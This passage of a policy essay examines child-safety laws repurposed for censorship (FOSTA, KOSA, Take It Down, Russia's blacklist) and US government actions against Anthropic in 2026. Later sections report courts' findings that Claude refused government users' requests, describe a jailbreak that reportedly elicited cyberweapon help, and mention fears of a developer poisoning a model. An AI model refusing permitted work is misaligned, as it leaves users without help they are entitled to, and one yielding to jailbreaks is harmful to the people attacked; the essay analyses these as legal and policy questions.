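### Side effect or repurposing

Most of what happened under FOSTA was not repurposing. Prosecutors rarely used the new crime it created. Craigslist closed its personal ads to protect itself, and there is no sign that officials told it to.

But the side effect was foreseeable. Senator Ron Wyden, who helped write Section 230, was one of two senators to vote against the bill. In a speech quoted by Above the Law (2021), he predicted that it would be "ineffective", have "harmful unintended consequences", and drive criminals to parts of the internet where the police could not follow. Lawmakers who heard this and still voted for the bill may have judged that its benefits outweighed these harms, which would not mean they had a hidden aim.

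The law's use of the word "prostitution" is harder to assess. Some supporters regarded all commercial sex as exploitation and wanted to close every site that advertised it, so they saw the loss of ads by consenting adults as a benefit. Congress had written that aim into the text, where anyone could read it, but the public case for the bill was about trafficked children. This resembles the coalitions that Yandle described.

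Facebook might also have had a commercial reason to support the legislation, since it announced a dating service less than six weeks after Craigslist closed its personals. But as a large company under political attack, it had other reasons to back a popular bill, and I know of no document connecting its support to the dating service.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) is a bill that senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, first introduced in 2022. Its central provision is a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. The U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), the version they introduced that year, requires platforms to "exercise reasonable care" when designing features that keep minors online, such as endless scrolling, notifications and personalized recommendations, in order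 to prevent and mitigate harms including eating disorders, suicidal behavior, sexual exploitation, drug sales and compulsive use. Depression and anxiety count if a doctor could diagnose them and they are related to compulsive use.

The case for child-safety legislation is serious. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell told colleagues about young people in Washington state who died of fentanyl poisoning after buying pills from dealers on Snapchat. Maurine Molak, whose 16-year-old son David killed himself after being bullied online, has traveled to the capital more than 20 times to lobby for the bill. Companies offer protections voluntarily but can withdraw them at any time. The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) also cites a study in which some of these features did not work as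 described.

The bill regulates features rather than posts, but the two are hard to separate. Suppose a 15-year-old watches several videos about gender transition, the platform recommends dozens more, and she starts watching until three in the morning and develops an anxiety disorder. A regulator could argue that the recommendation system contributed. The platform could respond by limiting recommendations on every subject after midnight, which would reduce viewing a lot, or by no longer recommending videos about gender to minors, which would reduce it very little. If it chose the second option to preserve viewing, the videos would become harder to find even though no official had ordered their removal.

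Some supporters wanted that result. The 19th, a news organization that covers gender and politics, reports that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, seemed to endorse KOSA in 2022 and later said openly that it meant to use such bills to restrict transgender content. Blackburn told an interviewer that conservatives' priorities should include "protecting minor children from the transgender in this culture". She then said children were being "indoctrinated" on social media, and promoted KOSA.

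Her office replied that these were two separate points, and her legislative director said that nobody had designed the bill to "target or censor any individual or community". She was listing priorities in the interview, so the points may have been separate, but it's easy to see why transgender people didn't find the reply reassuring. Heritage's statement is much clearer evidence, though Heritage had no power to enforce the bill.

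Heritage would also reject the word "pretext", because it believes that transgender content harms children and would call restricting that content a way of keeping them safe. The dispute resembles the one over the word "safe" in the Plan B case. A law that requires platforms to prevent anxiety lets whoever enforces it decide whether such content is harmful.

### Who would enforce the duty

The sponsors changed the bill several times in response. Early versions covered every condition in the main American manual of mental disorders, including gender dysphoria, the distress some people feel because their body doesn't match their gender. The sponsors replaced the reference to the manual with a list of named conditions and removed the word "grooming", which activists had begun to use as an insult against gay people. They also changed "illegal drugs" to "narcotic drugs" so that the term would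 not cover hormone treatments that some states had banned for minors.

The most important change, in February 2024, let only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the duty of care. State attorneys general, most of whom are elected, could still sue over missing safeguards or disclosures. The 2025 text also bars them from using a violation of the duty as the basis for a lawsuit under state law.

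The number of enforcers matters because platforms usually prefer one national policy. If each of 50 attorneys general independently had a 5 percent chance of suing over transgender content, there would be a 92 percent chance that at least one would sue. The real chances are neither equal nor independent, but a platform would have to worry about the most hostile of the 50 instead of a single enforcer.

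Seven national LGBTQ organizations dropped their opposition after the change but did not endorse the bill. More than 20 other groups, many of them in conservative states, remained opposed. They argued that a platform might remove material out of caution regardless of who could sue, and they cited FOSTA.

The amendment's protection also depends on who runs the FTC. In 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners, and that July the agency held a workshop on the dangers of what it called "gender-affirming care" for minors. The workshop was about medical treatment, not social media, but it showed that the agency's leaders considered the subject part of their job. Brookings reports that GLAAD, an LGBTQ media group that had been neutral on the bill, later opposed it because of the FTC's new leadership. This illustrates the risk of coalitional drift, because the amendment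 protected against hostile state officials by relying on a federal agency whose leadership then changed.

Two other provisions would still limit the FTC. The 2025 text doesn't require platforms to stop minors from deliberately searching for anything, so the 15-year-old could look up the videos herself. It also bars the government from enforcing the duty based on the viewpoint of users' protected speech. That bar would help if the FTC pursued videos that support gender transition and ignored those that oppose it, but it would help less if the agency objected to recommending any video on the subject, since restricting a whole topic doesn't necessarily favor one viewpoint. It also wouldn't stop a platform from restricting the videos before the FTC said anything.

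The Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but House leaders blocked it. On June 29, 2026, the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). In place of KOSA's duty of care, it would require platforms to have reasonable policies against a closed list of harms: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, sales of drugs and similar products, and financial deception. State attorneys general could enforce those rules, which is less worrying because the list omits anxiety and depression. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) reports that 15 children's and medical groups supported the package.

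On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA with the duty of care intact. Blackburn called the House version "toothless". The Record's *Kids' online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session* reports that the chambers had settled their disputes over state laws and what a platform must know about a user's age, but not over the duty of care. Any bill that fails to pass before the session ends in early January 2027 will have to start again. Because nobody has yet had the power to enforce KOSA, fears that it will be repurposed are based on what supporters have said and on the experience of FOSTA.

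### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act deals with a narrower harm. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-made fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Elliston Berry of Texas was 14 when a classmate made fake nude pictures of her. Snapchat took almost nine months to remove them, and acted only after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. A removal deadline helps a girl in that position much more than a right to sue.

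In March 2025, before the House had voted on the bill, Trump told Congress that he looked forward to signing it and would use it himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". He may have been joking, but his statement, unlike Heritage's about KOSA, came from the person who appoints the officials who would enforce the law. He signed the bill in May.

The act gives him little basis for demanding the removal of other content, because a platform has no duty to remove an insulting cartoon or a fake speech that is not an intimate image. However, its removal procedure has weak safeguards against misuse. A person requesting removal must identify the image, sign the request and state in good faith that the image was published without consent. But the act sets no penalty for a false request and gives the person who posted the image no way to contest the removal, while the takedown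 system in American copyright law does both. A platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is protected from lawsuits, but one that leaves up an unlawful image faces penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC (2026).

A platform therefore has a strong reason to remove content before checking whether the request is valid. If a doubtful request has a one in 1,000 chance of being valid and leading to the full penalty if ignored, the expected cost of ignoring it is about $53. Few posts earn a platform that much. Paying someone to examine the image would prevent mistakes, but a site that receives thousands of requests may prefer an automatic system. Someone who wanted to suppress a lawful satirical nude of a politician, or a news photograph that included nudity, could exploit this by filing a request, without help from any official.

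The FTC (2026) began enforcing the removal rule on May 19, 2026, after writing to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. It then sent warning letters to 12 companies that offered AI image tools and apparently had no proper removal process (count from GRC Report's *FTC Escalates Take It Down Enforcement With New Warnings*). The letters said they were not formal findings of a violation. Mondaq also reports a first criminal conviction and a warrant to seize two domains that published fake intimate images. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims how to complain about a platform that missed the removal deadline.

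All of this enforcement fits the act's stated aim, and none of it involves criticism of the president. That is encouraging, but the record covers only about half a year, and misuse of the request system would be hard to detect because false requests go to companies, and the act doesn't require companies to publish them. The FTC could also apply the rule selectively, by investigating slow removals at a platform whose owner had annoyed the White House while ignoring the same delays elsewhere. The platform might still have missed the deadline, just as the meeting hall did have boxes in front of its exits.

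### Russia's blacklist

Russia built its national blocking system under a law adopted in July 2012 to protect children from harmful information. The law created a register of banned web pages, run since November 2012 by Roskomnadzor, the state communications regulator. Officials could list three kinds of material without going to court: child sexual abuse images, information about making or obtaining drugs, and encouragement of suicide or instructions for it. The company hosting a listed page had a day to tell the page's owner, who then had a day to delete it. If neither removed the page, every internet provider in the country had to block it.

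Russian Wikipedia closed for a day before the vote in protest, warning that the law could lead to censorship without courts. The law let officials add to the register anything that a Russian court had banned, and courts were already banning some religious and political writing as "extremist". Political material could therefore be added from the beginning, although a judge had to rule first. Supporters could argue that the three other categories were narrow and that few people would defend what was in them.

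Problems appeared almost at once. Officials listed a YouTube video that showed how to make a fake cut with stage makeup, treating it as information about suicide. Google sued and lost. Vladimir Kharitonov, who ran a website about electronic publishing, had broken no rule, but providers blocked his site because it shared an IP address with a collection of folk tales about cannabis. Many providers could only block the whole address.

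In December 2013, parliament extended blocking to political material by letting the prosecutor general order blocks, without a court, of content calling for riots, "extremist" activity or unauthorized protests. The law took effect in February 2014. On March 13, three days before the referendum that Russia staged in occupied Crimea, providers blocked three opposition news sites, Grani.ru, Kasparov.ru and EJ.ru, along with the blog of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The prosecutor did not tell the news sites which pages were illegal, so they couldn't delete those pages and ask to be unblocked. In 2020, after the news sites had been inaccessible in Russia for six years, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that blocking them and Kharitonov's site had violated freedom of expression.

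Russian lawmakers kept adding categories of banned content. In 2013 they amended the child-protection law to ban "propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations" aimed at minors, and in 2022 they extended the ban to material for adults. Internet providers were blocking Facebook, Twitter and the BBC's Russian service within two weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

Russia's 2012 law is the standard example of a child-safety law turned into political censorship, but it fits the definition of repurposing less neatly than people often assume. Parliament repeatedly changed the text of the law, stated the new purposes and voted on them. The legal authority for blocking Grani.ru came from a 2013 law, not the 2012 law. The president's allies controlled parliament and could have passed the 2013 law without the earlier one.

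Before the 2012 law, prosecutors often had to ask local courts to order individual providers to block a site, so a page might be unavailable in one city and open in the next. Because of the law, by 2014 every provider had blocking equipment, a legal duty to use it and a regulator that sent instructions. Adding political sites required only a new category of blocked content, and providers that had complied for more than a year would have struggled to argue that blocking was impossible.

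It is unclear whether Russian legislators planned this when they passed the 2012 law. They passed it after months of large protests against Vladimir Putin, and that same summer they also raised fines for demonstrators and required many foreign-funded groups to register as "foreign agents". This timing makes an innocent explanation less likely. But many countries block child abuse images, and some of the deputies who voted for the register may have wanted only that.

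A blocking system can also gain new uses in a democracy. In 2004 the British telecom company BT introduced a filter called Cleanfeed to block child abuse images. In 2011 film studios asked the High Court to make BT use the same technology against Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The judge agreed despite the filter's original purpose, partly because BT already had the system and could block one more site at modest cost. But the studios had to name the site, prove infringement in open court and rely on a copyright statute that already allowed such orders, none of which the Russian prosecutor had to do before blocking Grani.ru.

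## Security powers used against an AI developer

National-security laws often let officials act before explaining themselves, and sometimes in secret, because a warning could help an enemy. In the first half of 2026, the Trump administration used three of these laws against Anthropic. The Pentagon used two to exclude the company as a supply-chain risk, and the Commerce Department used the third to restrict foreigners' access to Anthropic's two newest models.

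### The contract dispute

The fullest account of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout that time, Anthropic's terms prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks and attacks targets by itself.

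In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for new terms allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on fighting without human supervision and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet fight reliably without supervision, and that Congress had not written the surveillance laws with AI in mind. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said Anthropic's leaders had wanted officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. If that is accurate, a commander's objection would be understandable.

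On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon President Donald Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which would have covered even uses of Claude unrelated to military work.

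Michael wrote a four-page memorandum afterwards, on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### Two laws about sabotage

Hegseth used two laws with similar wording, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The text of the later law appears in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a decision by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

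| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Which court decided | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
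| Result | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, September 25 |

Both laws require the official to find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. In 2010 Congress worried that a global supply chain exposed the military to counterfeit parts and malicious code. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying the resulting law described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. The courts had to decide whether an American supplier that openly refuses a contract term can pose the same kind of risk.

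### The California ruling

In March, Lin blocked the designation under the 2010 law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, and in August she ruled against the government. She held that Congress had aimed the law at covert acts. A supplier that openly insists on its terms is doing nearly the opposite of sabotage, because the customer knows exactly what the supplier will not provide.

Lin also found that Michael had misunderstood the technology. He had written that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The model does not change by itself, and a new version has to pass the Pentagon's own tests before it replaces the old one. Anthropic could have quickly explained this if asked, and Lin ruled that the Constitution required the government to give it that chance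 before acting.

The government then changed its argument. In a March 17 declaration, Michael still warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and by the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. Any AI supplier could do that in principle. Lin concluded that Anthropic differed from other suppliers only in having questioned the Pentagon's plans and publicly explained its refusal.

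The process was also poor. Hegseth had certified that no less intrusive measure was available, but the government's records did not discuss any. The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

Lin had unusually direct evidence of the government's motive. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Lin ruled that the government had punished the company for protected speech, and that the stated security reasons appeared to be a pretext.

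She thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act also undermined the government's case, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. The two positions are not quite contradictory, since a country can need a product from a supplier it distrusts, but it would be strange to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software for weapons. Michael's email of March 4 is harder to explain, because he was still trying to get Anthropic's signature. The government told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. If officials believed that, a signature would not have made Claude any safer.

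### The appeals ruling

In April, the appeals court declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On September 25, it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, began with Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. These restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. Katsas and Rao held that the Pentagon therefore had ample reason to doubt that Claude would work as needed. They also rejected the procedural complaint, because the 2018 law lets an official postpone notice when the need is urgent, and the Pentagon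 had heard Anthropic's objections afterwards. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in early June, as Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

Lin had described some of the same events differently. The one incident of refusals she discussed involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Neither incident looks much like sabotage. A military planner could still reasonably worry about a model that sometimes declines an instruction, whatever its maker's intentions.

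The majority's reading covers too many companies. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If restrictions that a supplier builds in openly can count as a risk of manipulation, the Pentagon could probably make a similar case against any of them, and the secretary would choose which to pursue. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns contractors of this uncertainty. The law still requires a finding that exclusion is necessary, but that requirement did not help Anthropic.

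The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, though both inferred the cause from the timing. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning. The Pentagon kept giving Anthropic work even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and it kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. It acted only when Anthropic rejected the contract term, so the majority concluded that the rejection was the cause. Lin pointed out that the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. Because officials first raised that possibility after the dispute reached the newspapers, Lin concluded that they were responding to the publicity.

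Timing can't settle this, because Amodei rejected the term and criticized the government in the same statement. The size of the response is better evidence. A customer who only wants different terms can buy from somebody else, as Anthropic's lawyer argued at the May hearing (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Telling thousands of contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic didn't help the military get a model without restrictions, but it showed other companies what might happen to them if they publicly refused.

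The majority gave little weight to that announcement. Katsas wrote that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether officials acted lawfully, and that Hegseth's post was mostly about the contract. He was also reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 law, which is much narrower than what Hegseth had announced. This difference in scope reduces the conflict between the rulings. Together they let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain but don't let it order a general boycott. They do conflict on motive, perhaps partly because they assigned the burden of proof differently, which can decide a case when officials have mixed motives. Lin required the government to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet, while the appeals court required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

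Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not address the speech question. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for using a dictionary to define key terms when Congress's discussions of the law point to a different kind of threat.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three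 major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to base a prediction on. The outcome also matters to broadcasters, since an appeal in ABC's case against the FCC would go to the same court, and Judge AliKhan's finding of retaliation relied heavily on officials' public statements.

### Judging the designation

Congress meant the 2010 law to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. After a disagreement about contract terms, Hegseth used the power against a supplier whose products the Pentagon had tested and praised. That looks like repurposing of the 2010 law. The 2018 law is harder to judge, because Congress wrote "any person" where it had earlier written "an adversary", and the appeals court's reading of those words stands for now.

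The Pentagon did not need either law to stop buying Claude, as Lin agreed. The laws gave it a way to keep Anthropic out of subcontracts without the usual hearing, and to apply a label that frightens customers. But neither law authorized the two broadest measures. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors all business with Anthropic, and the 2010 law gives him no authority over other agencies, which acted on Trump's order.

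Those measures still affected Anthropic's business. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation, and law firms suggested that military contractors reconsider their relationship with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the measures stood, though it had a stake in that estimate. The government pointed out that the company's revenue kept growing in the spring, but Lin had blocked the measures by then.

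Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the government's lawyers told the court contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. That was a sensible reading of the law, but Hegseth had announced the opposite and never withdrew it, so a cautious contractor had to decide which statement to rely on.

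### The letter of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models at the time. The order covered all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Within hours, Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone.

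The department sent the letter under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it decide what American companies may send abroad. It normally does this by publishing rules, which takes time and gives the public a chance to comment. With an "is informed" letter, the department privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export, and the requirement applies at once. Officials had used these letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

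Export rules can also apply to people who never leave the country. If an Indian citizen working as an engineer in Seattle reads the controlled design of a missile part, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export, even if the paper stays in Seattle. American citizens and permanent residents are exempt. The rule makes sense for blueprints, because the engineer can carry the knowledge home.

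Because of the deemed-export rule, Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign countries. A French student in Boston had to lose access, while an American tourist in Paris could keep it. An internet address shows a user's approximate location but not their citizenship, and Anthropic had no reliable way to tell such users apart, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. If Anthropic had 10 million foreign users, a check that identified 99 percent of them would still miss 100,000. Each of those might count as a violation, so the only safe way to comply was to close the models to everyone.

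### Whether using a model is an export

Bloomberg published the letter four days later, so outsiders could then compare the order with the law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the order fits the law poorly. One of the rules the department cited concerns military intelligence services in a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered all foreigners, including civilians from unlisted countries such as Canada. The department also did not explain which intelligence uses it had in mind.

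The larger problem is that a person who types a question into Fable may not have received an export. A model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are technology in the ordinary sense, and giving them to a foreigner would probably count as an export. But users never see the weights; they only send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back. The department has generally treated this kind of remote computing as a service outside the export rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the controls did not already cover it.

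The government could reply that a rival can copy a model by asking it an enormous number of questions and training on the answers, a method known as distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review counters that the rules on deemed exports don't cover ordinary finished programs, even though somebody with enough patience can work out their source code. Another possible reply comes from Rozenshtein, who thinks that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they helped somebody build a cyberweapon. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which the two sides disputed.

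### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In the government's account, given by former White House AI adviser David Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, showed officials a jailbreak of Fable that could help make a cyberweapon work. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and officials reluctantly turned to export controls when Anthropic refused.

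Anthropic says a tester found a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor software vulnerabilities. The government already knew about them, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The company did not think this justified recalling a product it had released to hundreds of millions of people.

Both sides agree that someone found a jailbreak. Amazon's reported role makes it hard to dismiss the concern as a political invention, because Amazon had invested heavily in Anthropic and had little reason to want the company's best product off the market. Anyone with the same prompts could easily test Anthropic's claim about other models by trying those prompts on GPT-5.5, but the government published no such comparison. If GPT-5.5 gave equally dangerous help, restricting only Fable and Mythos achieved very little, because an attacker could switch models.

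The order was also poorly suited to the danger. American criminals could use a jailbreak as easily as foreign criminals could, but the letter would have let Americans keep access if Anthropic could have identified them. Allied governments lost a model they were using to find weaknesses in their own critical systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the order "baffling" because the same administration was loosening controls on selling advanced chips to China.

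The bad fit here has a simpler explanation than pretext, though a bad fit can be a sign of pretext. Officials who wanted a risky model off the market had no law for recalling one, but they did have an export law, which applies only to foreigners.

Critics who suspect revenge can cite the supply-chain designation and reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models. Hegseth celebrated the letter and wrote that it proved he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. This shows how he felt about the company, but the Commerce Department sent the letter, and nothing comparable to Michael's memorandum has emerged from that department.

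The department withdrew the order on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic made commitments as part of the resolution. This outcome is consistent with either account, because those commitments could have satisfied officials whether they were worried about a jailbreak or wanted to teach the company a lesson. Legion Legaltech, a company that used the models, had sued on June 23 over the meaning of "export", but courts seldom rule on withdrawn orders.

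The letter differs from the designation on the four questions. Congress meant the power to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, but the department used it to make a company deal with a flaw in its product. The safety law mattered more here, because officials had, by their own account, already tried asking and had no obvious alternative. Sanctions law was an even worse fit. The administration had also given up its best option in May 2025, when it announced that it would rescind a Biden-era rule that put the weights of advanced models on the export list. If the motive was what Sacks described, this was conversion of an export law into a recall power for the sake of safety. It was repurposing only if officials mainly wanted to punish Anthropic, and the evidence for that is much weaker than in the Pentagon's case.

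### An unofficial licensing system

On June 2, ten days before the letter, the administration had published an executive order on advanced AI that directed agencies to use AI in national-security work and created a voluntary framework for federal oversight of advanced models. Some observers welcomed the framework but wanted it to be binding. In a June 5 memorandum, the president directed the national-security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system they depended on or restrict its use. This made the Pentagon's demand on Anthropic general policy. Just Security points out that a week later the government made Anthropic subject allied governments to the same interference that the memorandum was meant to prevent at home.

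The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. That weakens the suspicion that officials were interested only in Anthropic, although a request is much milder than the order that closed two models on a Friday evening.

Critics see these steps as an unofficial licensing system. That is almost literally true of the June 12 letter, in which the department required the developer to get a license before giving foreigners access. The other steps were requests or invitations, but a developer that has watched a competitor lose its main product within hours has a strong reason to consult officials before releasing anything and to accept "voluntary" conditions. The FCC's threats put broadcasters in much the same position.

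When a developer applies for an ordinary license, the law sets out what it must show, an official who refuses has to give reasons, and a court can review them. A developer that officials deal with through private letters and telephone calls has none of these protections, and neither it nor the public can check whether officials treat similar models alike. That makes the arrangement easy to use for other purposes, whatever the people running it intend.

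Calling this a "system" may overstate how deliberate it was, since officials improvising under pressure can produce much the same pattern as officials with a plan. The administration came into office promising to leave AI companies alone, and in January 2025 it rescinded a Biden order under which the Commerce Department was to collect developers' safety-test results. Those results might have helped it assess a jailbreak. By June 2026 it faced models with serious hacking abilities and had few tools designed for them. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government wants to switch models on and off, Congress should write the standards and the procedure.

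### Whether Amodei asked for it

Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that called for a power of this general kind. Under his proposal, qualified outside testers would examine frontier models for dangers from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and AI that speeds up its own development. The government could then "block or deter" the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks. Eric Miller attacked this proposal in the Washington Examiner as a way to hold back Anthropic's competitors, but Anthropic was the first company to lose a model.

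Some critics blamed Anthropic itself. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, accused Amodei of fearmongering and wrote, "One reaps what one sows." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute agreed that Anthropic had spent years inviting controls on frontier models, but he still called the letter a serious step toward politicizing AI.

Amodei had asked for decisions to follow an outside assessment and for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The government instead acted on a demonstration by one of the company's business partners, without a published standard, and singled out one developer's models when others may have had the same weakness. Supporting safety regulation is consistent with objecting to a decision made this way.

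The essay also can't have done much to cause the letter. The department relied on a 2018 law, and two days is very little time for an essay to change officials' minds. Years of warnings from Anthropic may well have made officials more willing to treat a jailbreak as an emergency. But if the warnings are accurate, withholding them would have been a poor way to prevent misuse of power.

The critics' better argument is that Amodei can propose a power and its limits together but can't make officials wait for both. Once the government accepts that some models are too dangerous to release, it will use whatever authority it already has. Even if Congress enacted every protection Amodei wants, the Commerce Department could still send another "is informed" letter under the old law, unless Congress also barred it from using export controls that way.

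## Changing what AI safety bodies and standards are for

Anthropic had to obey the Commerce Department's letter. The American and British governments also run AI testing bodies that can't give orders. Developers choose whether to submit their models for testing and can ignore the results. But legislators and journalists rely on those results, so what the testers look for matters, and a government can change that without a new law.

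A body with the budget for ten evaluations a year might run six on hacking and four on discrimination. A new director could replace those four with tests of Chinese models without changing the body's budget or legal basis. A minister could pick the director, rewrite the agreements with developers or tell the staff to keep their results private. Where the government buys AI models, it can also write its preferences into the contracts. Ministers may announce such a change by renaming the body, though sometimes little else changes.

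### The British institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out plans to test AI systems in four areas: their potential to help with crime and weapons, their effects on society, such as bias and discrimination, the strength of their safeguards, and the loss of human control over them.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and gave it a team to study criminal misuse. The press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but also quoted Kyle as saying its work "won't change". Days earlier, at a summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had complained that governments were too risk-averse about AI, and Fortune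 (2025) wrote that Kyle "struck a very similar note".

Kyle's two statements don't match the 2023 plan, which included bias, but they may match what the institute had been doing. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The list of posts on AISI's blog gives him some support, because no title or summary mentions bias or discrimination, before or after the change. Critics still had reason to object to losing the plan. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Kyle (2025) answered in a letter to a parliamentary committee that other programs in his department dealt with bias. He added that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from criminals.

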